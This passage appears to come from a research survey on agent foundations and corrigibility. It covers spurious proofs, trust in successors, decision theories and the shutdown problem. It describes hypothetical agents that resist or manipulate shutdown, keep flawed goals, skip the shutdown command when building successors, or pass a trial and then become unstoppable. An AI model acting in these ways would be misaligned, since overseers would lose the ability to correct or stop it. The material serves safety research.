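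If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both FairBots find the proof.

Andrew Critch extended this to programs with a limited search in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). If the limit is too low for the programs to complete any proofs, both defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how long the proofs have to be as an open problem, so the result shows that cooperation is possible, but engineers can't yet use it to work out how much computing time to allow.

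### Proving that ten dollars is worth nothing

Löb's theorem helps the FairBots, but the same reasoning can lead an agent to choose badly even when it is alone. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) works through the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill.

This agent knows its own source code and the code of its very simple universe, which pays the agent whichever bill it takes. The agent spends a fixed amount of time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10 it gets *y*". If it proves one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This seems safe, since the agent takes the smaller bill only when it has proved that doing so pays more.

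Now let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose that S is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent took the $5 and got $5.
3. The second half is also true, for an odd reason. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" can't be false.
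4. So if S is provable, S is true. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code and the rules of logic, so the agent's formal system can prove this too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The system contains no false statements, and S is true. The agent's mistake was to treat "if it takes the $10 it gets $0" as information about what would happen if it took the $10. A logical "if" provides no such information when the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*.

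Ordinary testing could mislead here. With a short search the agent finds no proof of S and takes the $10, but with a long enough search it always takes the $5. A team could test the agent on a slow machine, see it choose correctly every time, and then introduce the fault by moving it to a faster one. A different agent, which finds the shortest proofs about both bills and acts on them, gets the easy case right. But if the universe's code is harder to predict, the shortest proof is spurious, even though the payouts are the same. Success on simple problems is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed on complicated ones.

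Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty would not solve the problem, though many people suggest it would because no agent can be sure that its hardware will work. In their example, an agent is confident that it always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would be malfunctioning in other ways too. It therefore concludes that going right would be a disaster, and goes left for that reason alone. Its beliefs about going right are well defined, but they are based on the malfunction and not on what the right-hand path is like.

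Another remedy is to make the agent take each action occasionally, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what happens when it takes the $10. This works for choosing between banknotes, but an unpredictable act can have different results from the same act done habitually. A security guard who steals once at random may get away with it, but one whose character or source code shows a disposition to steal won't get the job.

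*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a third approach, an agent that defies proofs about its own behaviour. If it proves that it will take the $5, it takes the $10. As long as its logic is consistent, it therefore can't prove that it will take the $5, and it can't prove S either, because proving S would lead it to prove that too. This deals with the spurious proof but doesn't give a general account of what would happen if the agent took actions that it won't take, which is also missing in the copy dilemma.

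Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between two banknotes to illustrate their point that nobody can write down how a reasoner should think about its options, even when it knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. For an auditor, a theorem that the agent takes the action it has proved to be best is therefore not yet reassuring.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same logic

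The Löbian obstacle to goal preservation also comes from Löb's theorem. James Payor gives a small example in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. Its designer wants the program and all later successors to accept the chocolate. A program is *good* if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

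The obvious design accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor when it finds a proof that the successor is good. If its logic is sound, this program is good. But suppose someone offers it an exact copy of itself. To accept the copy, it has to prove that the copy would accept only good successors, which means proving that for every program, if there is a proof that the program is good, then it is good.

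Even for Refuser, a program that turns down chocolate, the system would have to prove "if there is a proof that Refuser is good, then Refuser is good". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove that Refuser is good. But it can also prove from Refuser's code that Refuser isn't good, which is a contradiction. If the system is consistent, it therefore can't prove that statement, and the program relying on it rejects its own copy.

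The design depends on a reasoner being able to certify all of its own future proofs in advance. A single test would reveal the problem, and the failure is fairly safe because the program only rejects a successor that was fine. The design becomes dangerous if a frustrated designer adds the axiom that whatever the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove anything, including that Refuser is good. Tests might not reveal this for a long time, because the program would behave well until its search happened to reach one of the bad proofs.

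*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's finding that an agent can prove its successor's logic consistent only if that logic is weaker than its own. Each generation can then prove less than the one before, even though the agents are meant to improve.

Payor solves this by changing what the program has to prove. The program shows that whenever it accepts a successor, there will be a proof at that time that the successor is good in the same sense. It no longer has to show now that every future successor will be good, so it can accept its own copy. The idea is at least 13 years old, and Payor calls it brittle. For example, the new program still rejects a harmless variant that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness exists.

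*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic instead. It shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, which most models of agents in game theory and computer science rely on, become inconsistent once agents can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. It offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer an easier solution. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein were less hopeful and noted that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. These claims are compatible because avoiding Löb's theorem removes one barrier, but an agent that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities still faces paradoxes of self-reference.

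### A button that nobody presses

Agents can also trust their successors too easily. In the procrastination paradox, there is an endless line of agents, one for each day, whose shared goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. Today's agent reasons that its successor has the same goal and reasons correctly, so either the successor or some later agent will press the button, and there is no need to press it today. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it.

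*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* states the story as a precise rule. An agent must press the button if it assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it, and otherwise it may do as it likes. Suppose every agent assigns this a probability of 1 and none of them presses. Each has obeyed the rule, and their beliefs are consistent, because "someone will press it from tomorrow on" follows from "someone will press it from the day after tomorrow on", and so on. But all of these beliefs are false, so they are consistent without being sound, and a proof of consistency would not have caught the problem.

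Each agent is confident that the button will be pressed because the next agent is, and no agent ever presses it. This is possible only because the sequence of agents never ends. A last agent would have no one to rely on and would have to press the button itself, so the agent before it would have good reason to trust it.

Some people in the discussion under the post doubted that the paradox matters, because no real line of machines is infinite and plenty of sensible methods fail on infinite problems. The best answer they got was that a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that allows endless delay must be missing part of good reasoning. A possible repair is to make pressing worth less the longer the agent waits. If pressing is worth 1 today and loses 10% of its value each day, a press in the distant future is worth almost nothing,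 and the agent can't justify putting it off forever. But this changes the goal, and not everyone would accept that. One participant asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could ever last long enough to be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

Tests would also work poorly here. On any given day, an agent that will never press the button looks just like one with a good reason to wait. If the testers announce a final day, the agent can't keep deferring to a later one, so it presses the button and passes.

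Demski and Garrabrant describe the task as avoiding both this paradox and the Löbian obstacle, with little room between them. An agent that trusts its successors because it trusts the output of its own reasoning is inconsistent, while one that trusts them without a reason tends to be consistent but to put things off. As of 2019, the positive results covered only limited decision procedures, such as agents that aim for "good enough" rather than the best.

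### Goals that outlive their world model

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Suppose one of them had built an agent to prevent fires, with a utility function that subtracts a point for every gram of phlogiston released. The agent works well until it learns modern chemistry. Its new world model contains no phlogiston, so every plan, including burning down the laboratory, gets a perfect score of zero.

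If an agent's utility function is defined in terms of phlogiston and the agent learns that phlogiston doesn't exist, a theorem about goal preservation would still hold, because nobody has altered the utility function. But the function no longer distinguishes between outcomes. The agent could look for a modern equivalent of phlogiston, but the old theory explained rusting as well as burning. Somebody has to decide whether rust counts, because the utility function doesn't determine that.

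Soares and Fallenstein use the example of an agent that tries to maximise the amount of diamond, which its makers define by the arrangement of atoms. Even for a goal that seems this concrete, finding the atoms in a world model built from quantum physics is a different problem from finding them in one built from atomic physics. They cite a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc to support the view that agents need an explicit mechanism for carrying their goals over when their world model changes. Without one, it is unclear what the agent would do. It might become indifferent to everything, or its goal might attach to something in the new model that nobody cares about.

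No test under the old model would reveal this. Testers can give the agent a different model and see what happens to its goal, but they can try only the models they have thought of. The most worrying change is one that the agent discovers and its makers don't expect.

People cope better than this when their model of the world changes. Demski and Garrabrant suggest the reason is that nothing humans value was ever defined at the level of particles. A parent who learns quantum mechanics still recognises their children. It may therefore be wiser to state a goal in everyday, high-level terms, but then the agent needs a way to recognise the same high-level things in any model it adopts. In his *Understanding Trust project update* of January 2026, Demski wrote that he hoped for a formal theory that handles such changes natively. His hope was based mostly on Sam Eisenstat's recent theory of concepts,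 condensation. Demski presented this as a research direction and had no finished method.

### Whether such errors repair themselves

We can reasonably hope that a sufficiently intelligent agent will notice and fix ordinary factual errors, since accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. We have much less reason to hope that it will fix the errors described here.

An agent with a spurious proof never takes the $10, so it never sees what taking it would have paid, which is the evidence that would expose the error. More thought doesn't help either, because the agent found the proof by searching longer.

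A CDT agent has some reason to change its decision theory, but not to change it completely. Suppose it learns at 9 a.m. that it will be copied at 11 and will play the copy dilemma at noon. If it rewrites itself now to cooperate with copies, the copy will inherit the rewrite. The rewrite causes both to cooperate, which earns the agent $2 instead of $1, so CDT recommends it.

If the copy dates from 8 a.m., however, a rewrite at 9 can't affect it. The agent treats that copy's choice as fixed and calculates that cooperating would cost it a dollar, whatever the copy does. It therefore rewrites itself to cooperate with copies made after 9 a.m. and defect against older ones. An older copy reasons in the same way, so each gets $1. Given the choice, the CDT agent would write the same cut-off into all its successors.

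The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A CDT agent would rewrite itself to leave the $1,000 if the prediction hasn't been made yet, but not if it has. Demski and colleagues count it against a decision theory if it recommends switching to another. But an agent whose theory fails this test won't necessarily switch to one that people would endorse, since the rewritten CDT agent would still take both boxes if the prediction was made before the rewrite.

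An agent is even less likely to correct a wrong goal. Suppose a hospital's agent tries to maximise the number of patients registered as cured, but its makers wanted it to maximise the number who really are cured. It predicts 1,000 registrations, some of them false, if it keeps its present goal, and 600 if it adopts the one its makers wanted. It judges both outcomes by its present goal, so it keeps that goal. It may do this while fully understanding what its makers meant. Greater intelligence would improve its forecast but wouldn't change the standard by which it compares the results.

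This way of judging also makes goal preservation provable. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent evaluates the future with its current utility function. An agent that instead judges each future by whatever utility function it will have by then has a reason to adopt one that is easy to satisfy. An agent that ignores the effects of self-modification may be indifferent to changes that ruin its goal. Designers therefore have a good reason to build agents that use their current utility function, but self-modification is then harmless only by the standard of the current goal. If that goal is wrong, the proof of goal preservation also shows that the agent has no reason to fix it.

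Self-modification can also make the goal harder for people to fix, because an agent may rewrite the parts of itself that learn as well as its plans. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that if nothing limits such edits, the agent can lose the ability to generalise from a finite number of corrections. It might then accept every correction and still fail to learn the lesson behind them. Designers therefore have to build in both the willingness to accept correction and the ability to learn from it from the start.

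### Updateless and functional decision theory

The best-known attempts to fix the decision theory itself make an agent choose as if it were setting a general policy. Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent follows the policy it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. In Yudkowsky and Soares's closely related *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Agents using either theory cooperate with exact copies of themselves.

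Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the appeal of UDT with a card game. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses 25 cents every time. UDT therefore tells her to keep even a low card hidden, accepting a certain loss of 25 cents to follow the better policy.

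Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, UDT agents never strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the simplest version, the agent picks its entire policy at once, and results depend only on its outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. The two are equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that modifies itself.

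This proof is easy because one enormous computation makes all the decisions in advance, so no stage of the agent has to rely on a later stage's reasoning. Dai's original version of UDT is more realistic and decides on one situation at a time, but it can get stuck on a worse option. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red the other time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red.

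For this version, the theorem needs assumptions that rule out such traps, and others that are harder to accept. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know how valuable its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you find it. They describe their results as mathematical sketches.

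An auditor would have two further worries about even a polished version of the theorem. "No strict preference" allows ties, so the agent could be indifferent between keeping a safeguard and deleting it, which is a weak guarantee. The theorem also assumes that only outward behaviour counts, which is false if people inspect an agent's reasoning and shut it down for what they find. The agent would then have a reason to change how it thinks, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

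Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Demski's 2025 follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, instead of assuming that a special class of self-modifications always works. He considers it an incremental improvement. An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces perfect knowledge of the value of future choices with estimates whose average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Without strong assumptions about how its choices interact, the agent has to explore to guarantee the best outcome. This is worrying for a powerful agent, because some actions are too harmful to try even once.

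### Objections and replies

The philosopher William MacAskill objects, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, that these theories confuse the question of which act is right with the question of what sort of person to be. A defender of CDT can hold that defecting is the right act and that it is still best to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski answers in *Coherent Care* (2026) that the objection treats decision theory as advice to someone already in a particular situation. He prefers to treat it as the design of a procedure, which can be tested by seeing how well it does on a problem. By that standard, procedures that leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem are better, because agents using them end up richer on average.

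It is hard to say who is right about the meaning of "rational", but an AI developer doesn't have to decide. Developers choose a decision procedure before the agent faces any situation, so they are asking Demski's question. Under MacAskill's position, they may also build an agent that cooperates with its copies, even if each act of cooperation is a mistake.

Other objections matter more for design. UDT needs a *prior*, a set of probabilities that the agent starts from, and Demski concedes that this is a real drawback. CDT and EDT can work from the agent's present beliefs, but a UDT agent has to ask what it would have wanted before it learned anything. It is unclear what "before" means in real life, or which mathematical truths the agent should treat as already known. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every possible situation. Real agents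 have to think of new possibilities as they go, so UDT gives little guidance in the phlogiston case, where the new world model contains things the old one couldn't describe. Functional decision theory has a similar gap. It gives a clear answer for exact copies, but no one has worked out how much control an agent should think it has over a program that merely resembles it.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore keeping CDT and changing the agent's beliefs instead. A good predictor might work by simulating the player, so a player in Newcomb's problem can't be sure of being the real one. Suppose the player thinks there is a 50% chance of being the simulation, and cares about the real player's winnings in either case. Leaving the $1,000 then has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the million,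 and a 50% chance of forgoing $1,000 for nothing. The expected gain is $499,500, so even a CDT agent leaves the $1,000. They study how far such reasoning can bring CDT into line with the policy that would be best to choose in advance in other problems. The reasoning depends on the agent having the right beliefs about where it might be, which an auditor would also have to check.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, addresses a problem that all these theories share. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including what its own program will do. A logical inductor instead assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and improves them as it computes longer. By definition, no easily computed betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking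 only a limited amount. Such a reasoner can learn to predict its own future beliefs and comes to trust them, without the contradictions that Löb's theorem causes for agents that rely on proofs.

Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction doesn't combine well with UDT. UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation by then. They have proposed extra conditions that might fix this, but so far these are only conjectures.

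A logical inductor's guarantees are about the long run. Payor notes, in discussing his chocolate example, that a logical inductor approaches self-trust over time, and that the theory rules out only errors that go on forever. Such a theorem can be valid for an agent that first makes a finite number of terrible decisions. Anyone relying on it would need to know how many there might be and how much damage each could do, and the theorem provides neither figure.

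## Building an agent that accepts correction and shutdown

Most of the faults described so far would be tolerable if people could stop the agent, repair it and start it again, as engineers do with ordinary software, but a capable agent might not let them. The hospital agent that maximises registered cures, for example, has a reason to prevent people from correcting its goal.

People could fix whatever the proof had missed if the agent were corrigible, meaning that it had no reason to resist correction or shutdown. Designers could instead try to make resistance impossible, but *The Shutdown Problem* argues that this would be difficult and have drawbacks, because agents are more useful if they understand the wider world and have tools such as web browsers and robot limbs.

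### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out minimum requirements for an agent that accepts correction. The agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must ensure that people can still correct it after it has modified itself or built other agents.

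Nobody knew how to formalise all of this, so they studied a small part of it, the *shutdown problem*. An agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function for its task, which may be flawed, and a second one that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

- It shuts down if someone presses the button.
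- It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the third requirement because we might want an agent to encourage its own shutdown if it is about to cause a catastrophe, but the other four are still hard to meet.

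Suppose there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button, and the agent values carrying on at 100 and shutting down at 60. If it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. If it blocks the button, it gets 100 minus whatever value it loses by blocking, so it will block it whenever that loss is less than 20.

Designers can easily make shutdown too attractive. If shutting down is worth 140 units of utility to the agent and leaving the button alone is worth 120, the agent will give up as much as 20 units to make sure that someone presses the button. An agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful to frighten the programmers into pressing it.

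Another idea is to keep the 60 and add penalties for behavior such as blocking the button or deceiving people. Soares and colleagues think this is the wrong approach, and compare it to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. The agent would still gain from changing what its programmers believe, so it would search for ways to do so that fall outside the definition of deception. Even if they expected that search to fail, they would not want to run a program that was conducting it.

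### Making the agent indifferent

Adding exactly 40 to the value of shutting down makes both cases worth 100. Stuart Armstrong proposed this method, *utility indifference*, in a 2010 technical report. The online article *utility indifference* calls it the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility, but concludes that it didn't succeed.

A fixed bonus of 40 would stop working if the agent won a lottery and carrying on became worth 300, because the agent would again have a reason to block the button. Soares and colleagues therefore analyse a version that recalculates the bonus for every action the agent considers. The bonus equals the normal utility the agent expects if nobody presses the button, minus the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. After the lottery win, the bonus would rise from 40 to 240.

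They prove that this agent won't give up any of its normal utility to change the chance that someone presses the button. The agent also shuts down properly when someone presses it, because by then the compensation is the same whatever the agent does next.

Unfortunately, the agent won't give up any utility to keep the button working either. Suppose a wire has come loose and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1. The agent expects 99 if it repairs the wire and 100 if it doesn't, whether or not anyone presses the button, so it leaves the wire loose.

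Punishing the agent more severely makes no difference. Suppose it is writing the software for heavy machinery on a building site, and its shutdown utility function assigns −1,000 if someone presses the button and the machines keep running. The compensation then rises to 1,100, which cancels the punishment exactly. The agent will leave the shutdown command out of the software if doing so saves even 1 unit of effort. The same applies to its successors.

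This problem comes from a conflict between the last two requirements. An agent that puts all its effort into its normal goal until someone presses the shutdown button has none left for maintaining the button. But it isn't clear how much effort we should want it to put into that. An agent that had to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

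The second failure is that, before anyone presses the button, the agent chooses as if it were certain that nobody would. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Simply watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could also build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads. Because the agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, it values building the arm at 10, and builds it.

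Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". With higher stakes, the agent might take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown whenever they failed. It might also try to dissuade programmers from shutting it down after a result it considers very good. Soares and colleagues compare this behavior to evidential decision theory, which leads to the same kind of choice in the smoking example. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids the problem with successors, but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and so accepts bad bets.

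### Asking a human who may know better

The indifferent agent accepts shutdown only because its designers offset the utility it would lose. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead gives the agent a reason to care why the human wants to switch it off. The agent tries to maximise the human's utility without knowing exactly what that is, so the human's decision is useful information.

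The agent moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the human knows the true value and always chooses correctly, proposing the action and letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human will stop it in the bad case. The agent therefore defers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

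Real people make mistakes. If the human in this example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, and the agent still prefers it to switching itself off as long as *e* is below about 43%. A more confident agent tolerates fewer mistakes. If it puts the chance of +10 at 95%, acting at once is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it acts without deferring if the human is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time.

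The general condition is similar. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the agent defers when *σ*²*s* is greater than |*μ*|*p*. Here *p* is the probability that the human overrules the agent's best guess, and *s* measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the action's true value. The agent is therefore more willing to defer when it is more uncertain or when the human's decisions depend more on the true value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent sometimes shouldn't defer, and give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

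All of this depends on the agent's uncertainty being justified. Suppose an action's true value is −20, but the agent is certain it is +10. The agent then expects to learn nothing from asking a human, even one with perfect judgment, so acting at once looks just as good. If asking reduces the expected value at all, say by 1, the agent compares 10 with 9 and acts, although the human would have stopped it.

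Designers can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also finds that an agent that is too uncertain defers so much that it is hardly any use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the loss of value grows as the agent has more actions to choose from, which is discouraging for anyone building a very general agent.

The game also assumes that the agent can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If the agent has other sources, such as the human's letters and files, it may do better by disabling the switch, reading them and then deciding for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases where the human and the agent each know things the other doesn't. Even a perfectly rational human may then stop an action that the agent has good evidence for, so the agent can have a reason to avoid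 shutdown. Letting them exchange a limited amount of information doesn't always make the agent more willing to defer.

### Errors in what the agent is uncertain about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests this approach against a programming mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, an agent learns what a human values from the human's behaviour.

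In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. A safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the agent thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is properly uncertain about which is right, but both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The human gains at most 2 in each of the other games, which adds at most 1.9 to the average, so the human loses overall.

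Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty agent estimates that carrying on is worth at least 2. Shutdown isn't the right choice under any possibility the agent considers, so it has to treat the order as a mistake. The off-switch theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply because it assumes the agent's beliefs about the human's values are properly formed.

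Hard-coding obedience works better. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases without the mistake and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can reach its goal while avoiding the situation in which the command works, it does so, and the loss of 50 returns. A large reward for shutting down makes the correctly programmed agents shut down too, so they do no work. With a simple form of utility indifference, the agent's behavior depends on trivial details. It leaves the button alone if avoiding it would slightly hinder its goal, and avoids it if the button's parts would be slightly useful for something else.

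A test for faulty models can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent follows orders for a trial period and is allowed to act alone afterwards only if its model predicted those orders well. If the model treats two different actions as one, the agent can't tell which of them the human ordered, so it may conclude that its predictions are perfect. After the trial, it could perform the wrong action forever. If the right action was shutting down, the agent would have passed the test and still be impossible to stop.

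Three years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had made the general objection that an agent uncertain about values can learn from people but still has an incentive to resist changes to the framework that determines how it learns. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that should maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans and has to find out what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to stop it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because the framework makes it uncertain about which drug to use but not about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

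Making the agent uncertain about the framework too would require a further framework for learning which framework is right, and that can also contain an error. Carey argues that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning properly over so many possibilities is intractable. Real designs would have to use approximations, which could contain their own mistakes.

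Carey would rather have a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify rigorously. It should be able to override the agent's actions, and the agent should have no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of the rest of the program is wrong. Carey thought this was quite feasible, but the paper doesn't contain a design.

### Agents that don't compare long lives with short ones

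Utility indifference works only if the two cases are worth exactly the same. An error of 1 unit in the compensation gives the agent a preference again. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a kind of neutrality that survives small changes in value. People sometimes have no preference between two careers, and an extra dollar a year in one of them doesn't change that. Thornley wants agents to lack preferences in this way between any two courses of events that differ in how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent can have almost any preferences between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time.

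Suppose such an agent ends up with the wrong goal and cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, there is a 90% chance that it runs for one period and makes 1 paperclip, and a 10% chance that it runs for two periods and makes 3. If it resists, the chances are reversed, but the effort reduces its output by one paperclip, to 0 in one period or 2 in two. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips from allowing shutdown and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from resisting, so it resists.

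Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 rather than 0 if the agent runs for one period, and 3 rather than 2 if it runs for two, so the agent allows shutdown. Resisting would only make a longer run more likely, and the agent doesn't prefer longer runs.

The proof's main further condition is that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change their probabilities. Thornley compares this to a customer who spins a wheel to get a free ice cream flavour. If the customer likes none of the flavours more than the others, they won't bribe the seller to rig the wheel. Resisting shutdown must also require the agent to give something up. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because time and energy spent on resistance can't go into making paperclips.

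Thornley discusses two exceptions. An agent might accidentally block the shutdown button by building its paperclip factory on top of it because the site is convenient. Having several buttons in different places should guard against this. The more worrying exception is that the agent may take successful resistance as a sign that it is powerful, and so expect 10 paperclips in the two-period case instead of 2. Resisting is then better for one length and worse for the other, so the argument no longer rules it out.

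Thornley replies that succeeding with very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a feeble attempt at resistance to a serious one. In the example, the feeble attempt raises its chance of a second period from 10% to only 10.01%. The reply is ingenious, but it relies on the agent drawing the right conclusions from its own success.

Other critics, John Wentworth and David Lorell, argued that agents with incomplete preferences will follow plans that are worse than others available to them. For example, an agent that prefers $11 to $10, but has no preference between either sum and a book, might swap $11 for the book and then the book for $10. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* offers theorems against this claim. The agent can avoid such losses by remembering what it has turned down and never accepting anything worse, so after swapping $11 for the book,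 it would not swap the book for $10.

This proposal partly addresses the risk that an agent will create successors that resist shutdown. Thornley points out that an agent can easily copy itself and the copies will also be neutral, whereas building a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process that people could notice. That is plausible for agents made by today's methods. It is less reassuring for an agent that understands its own code, which might find it easier to write a plain paperclip maximiser than a neutral one.

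Researchers can test this proposal, unlike most work on corrigibility. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents with a reward that falls if they keep choosing runs of the same length. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness in small grid worlds where they collect coins.

Thorstad objects to how Cullen and colleagues measure usefulness, because they compare each agent only with the best possible result in a game of the same length. If an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a two-step game and 1,000 in a five-step game, a neutral agent will still choose the short game about half the time, and can get a perfect score. Thorstad thinks this is a lot to give up for safety. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Less would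 be lost outside such games if, as Thornley argues, capable agents never see any length as impossible, since they would then stop choosing lengths at random and could still make long-term investments.

### Ranking obedience above the task

An emergency stop should work the same way whatever the machine is making. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies this principle to an agent that assists a human, making the value of a shutdown command independent of the task. With "non-Archimedean" utilities, no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another.

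Aran Nayebi used a similar ranking in a 2025 scheme that comes with proofs. The agent has five utility functions, in order of priority: obeying people, keeping the off switch within their reach, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. They are weighted so that no gain in a lower function can justify a loss in a higher one. If the task can add at most 1 to the agent's total utility and disobeying an order subtracts 100, the agent always scores higher by obeying. Unlike the indifferent agent, this one would give up some progress on its task to repair a loose wire.

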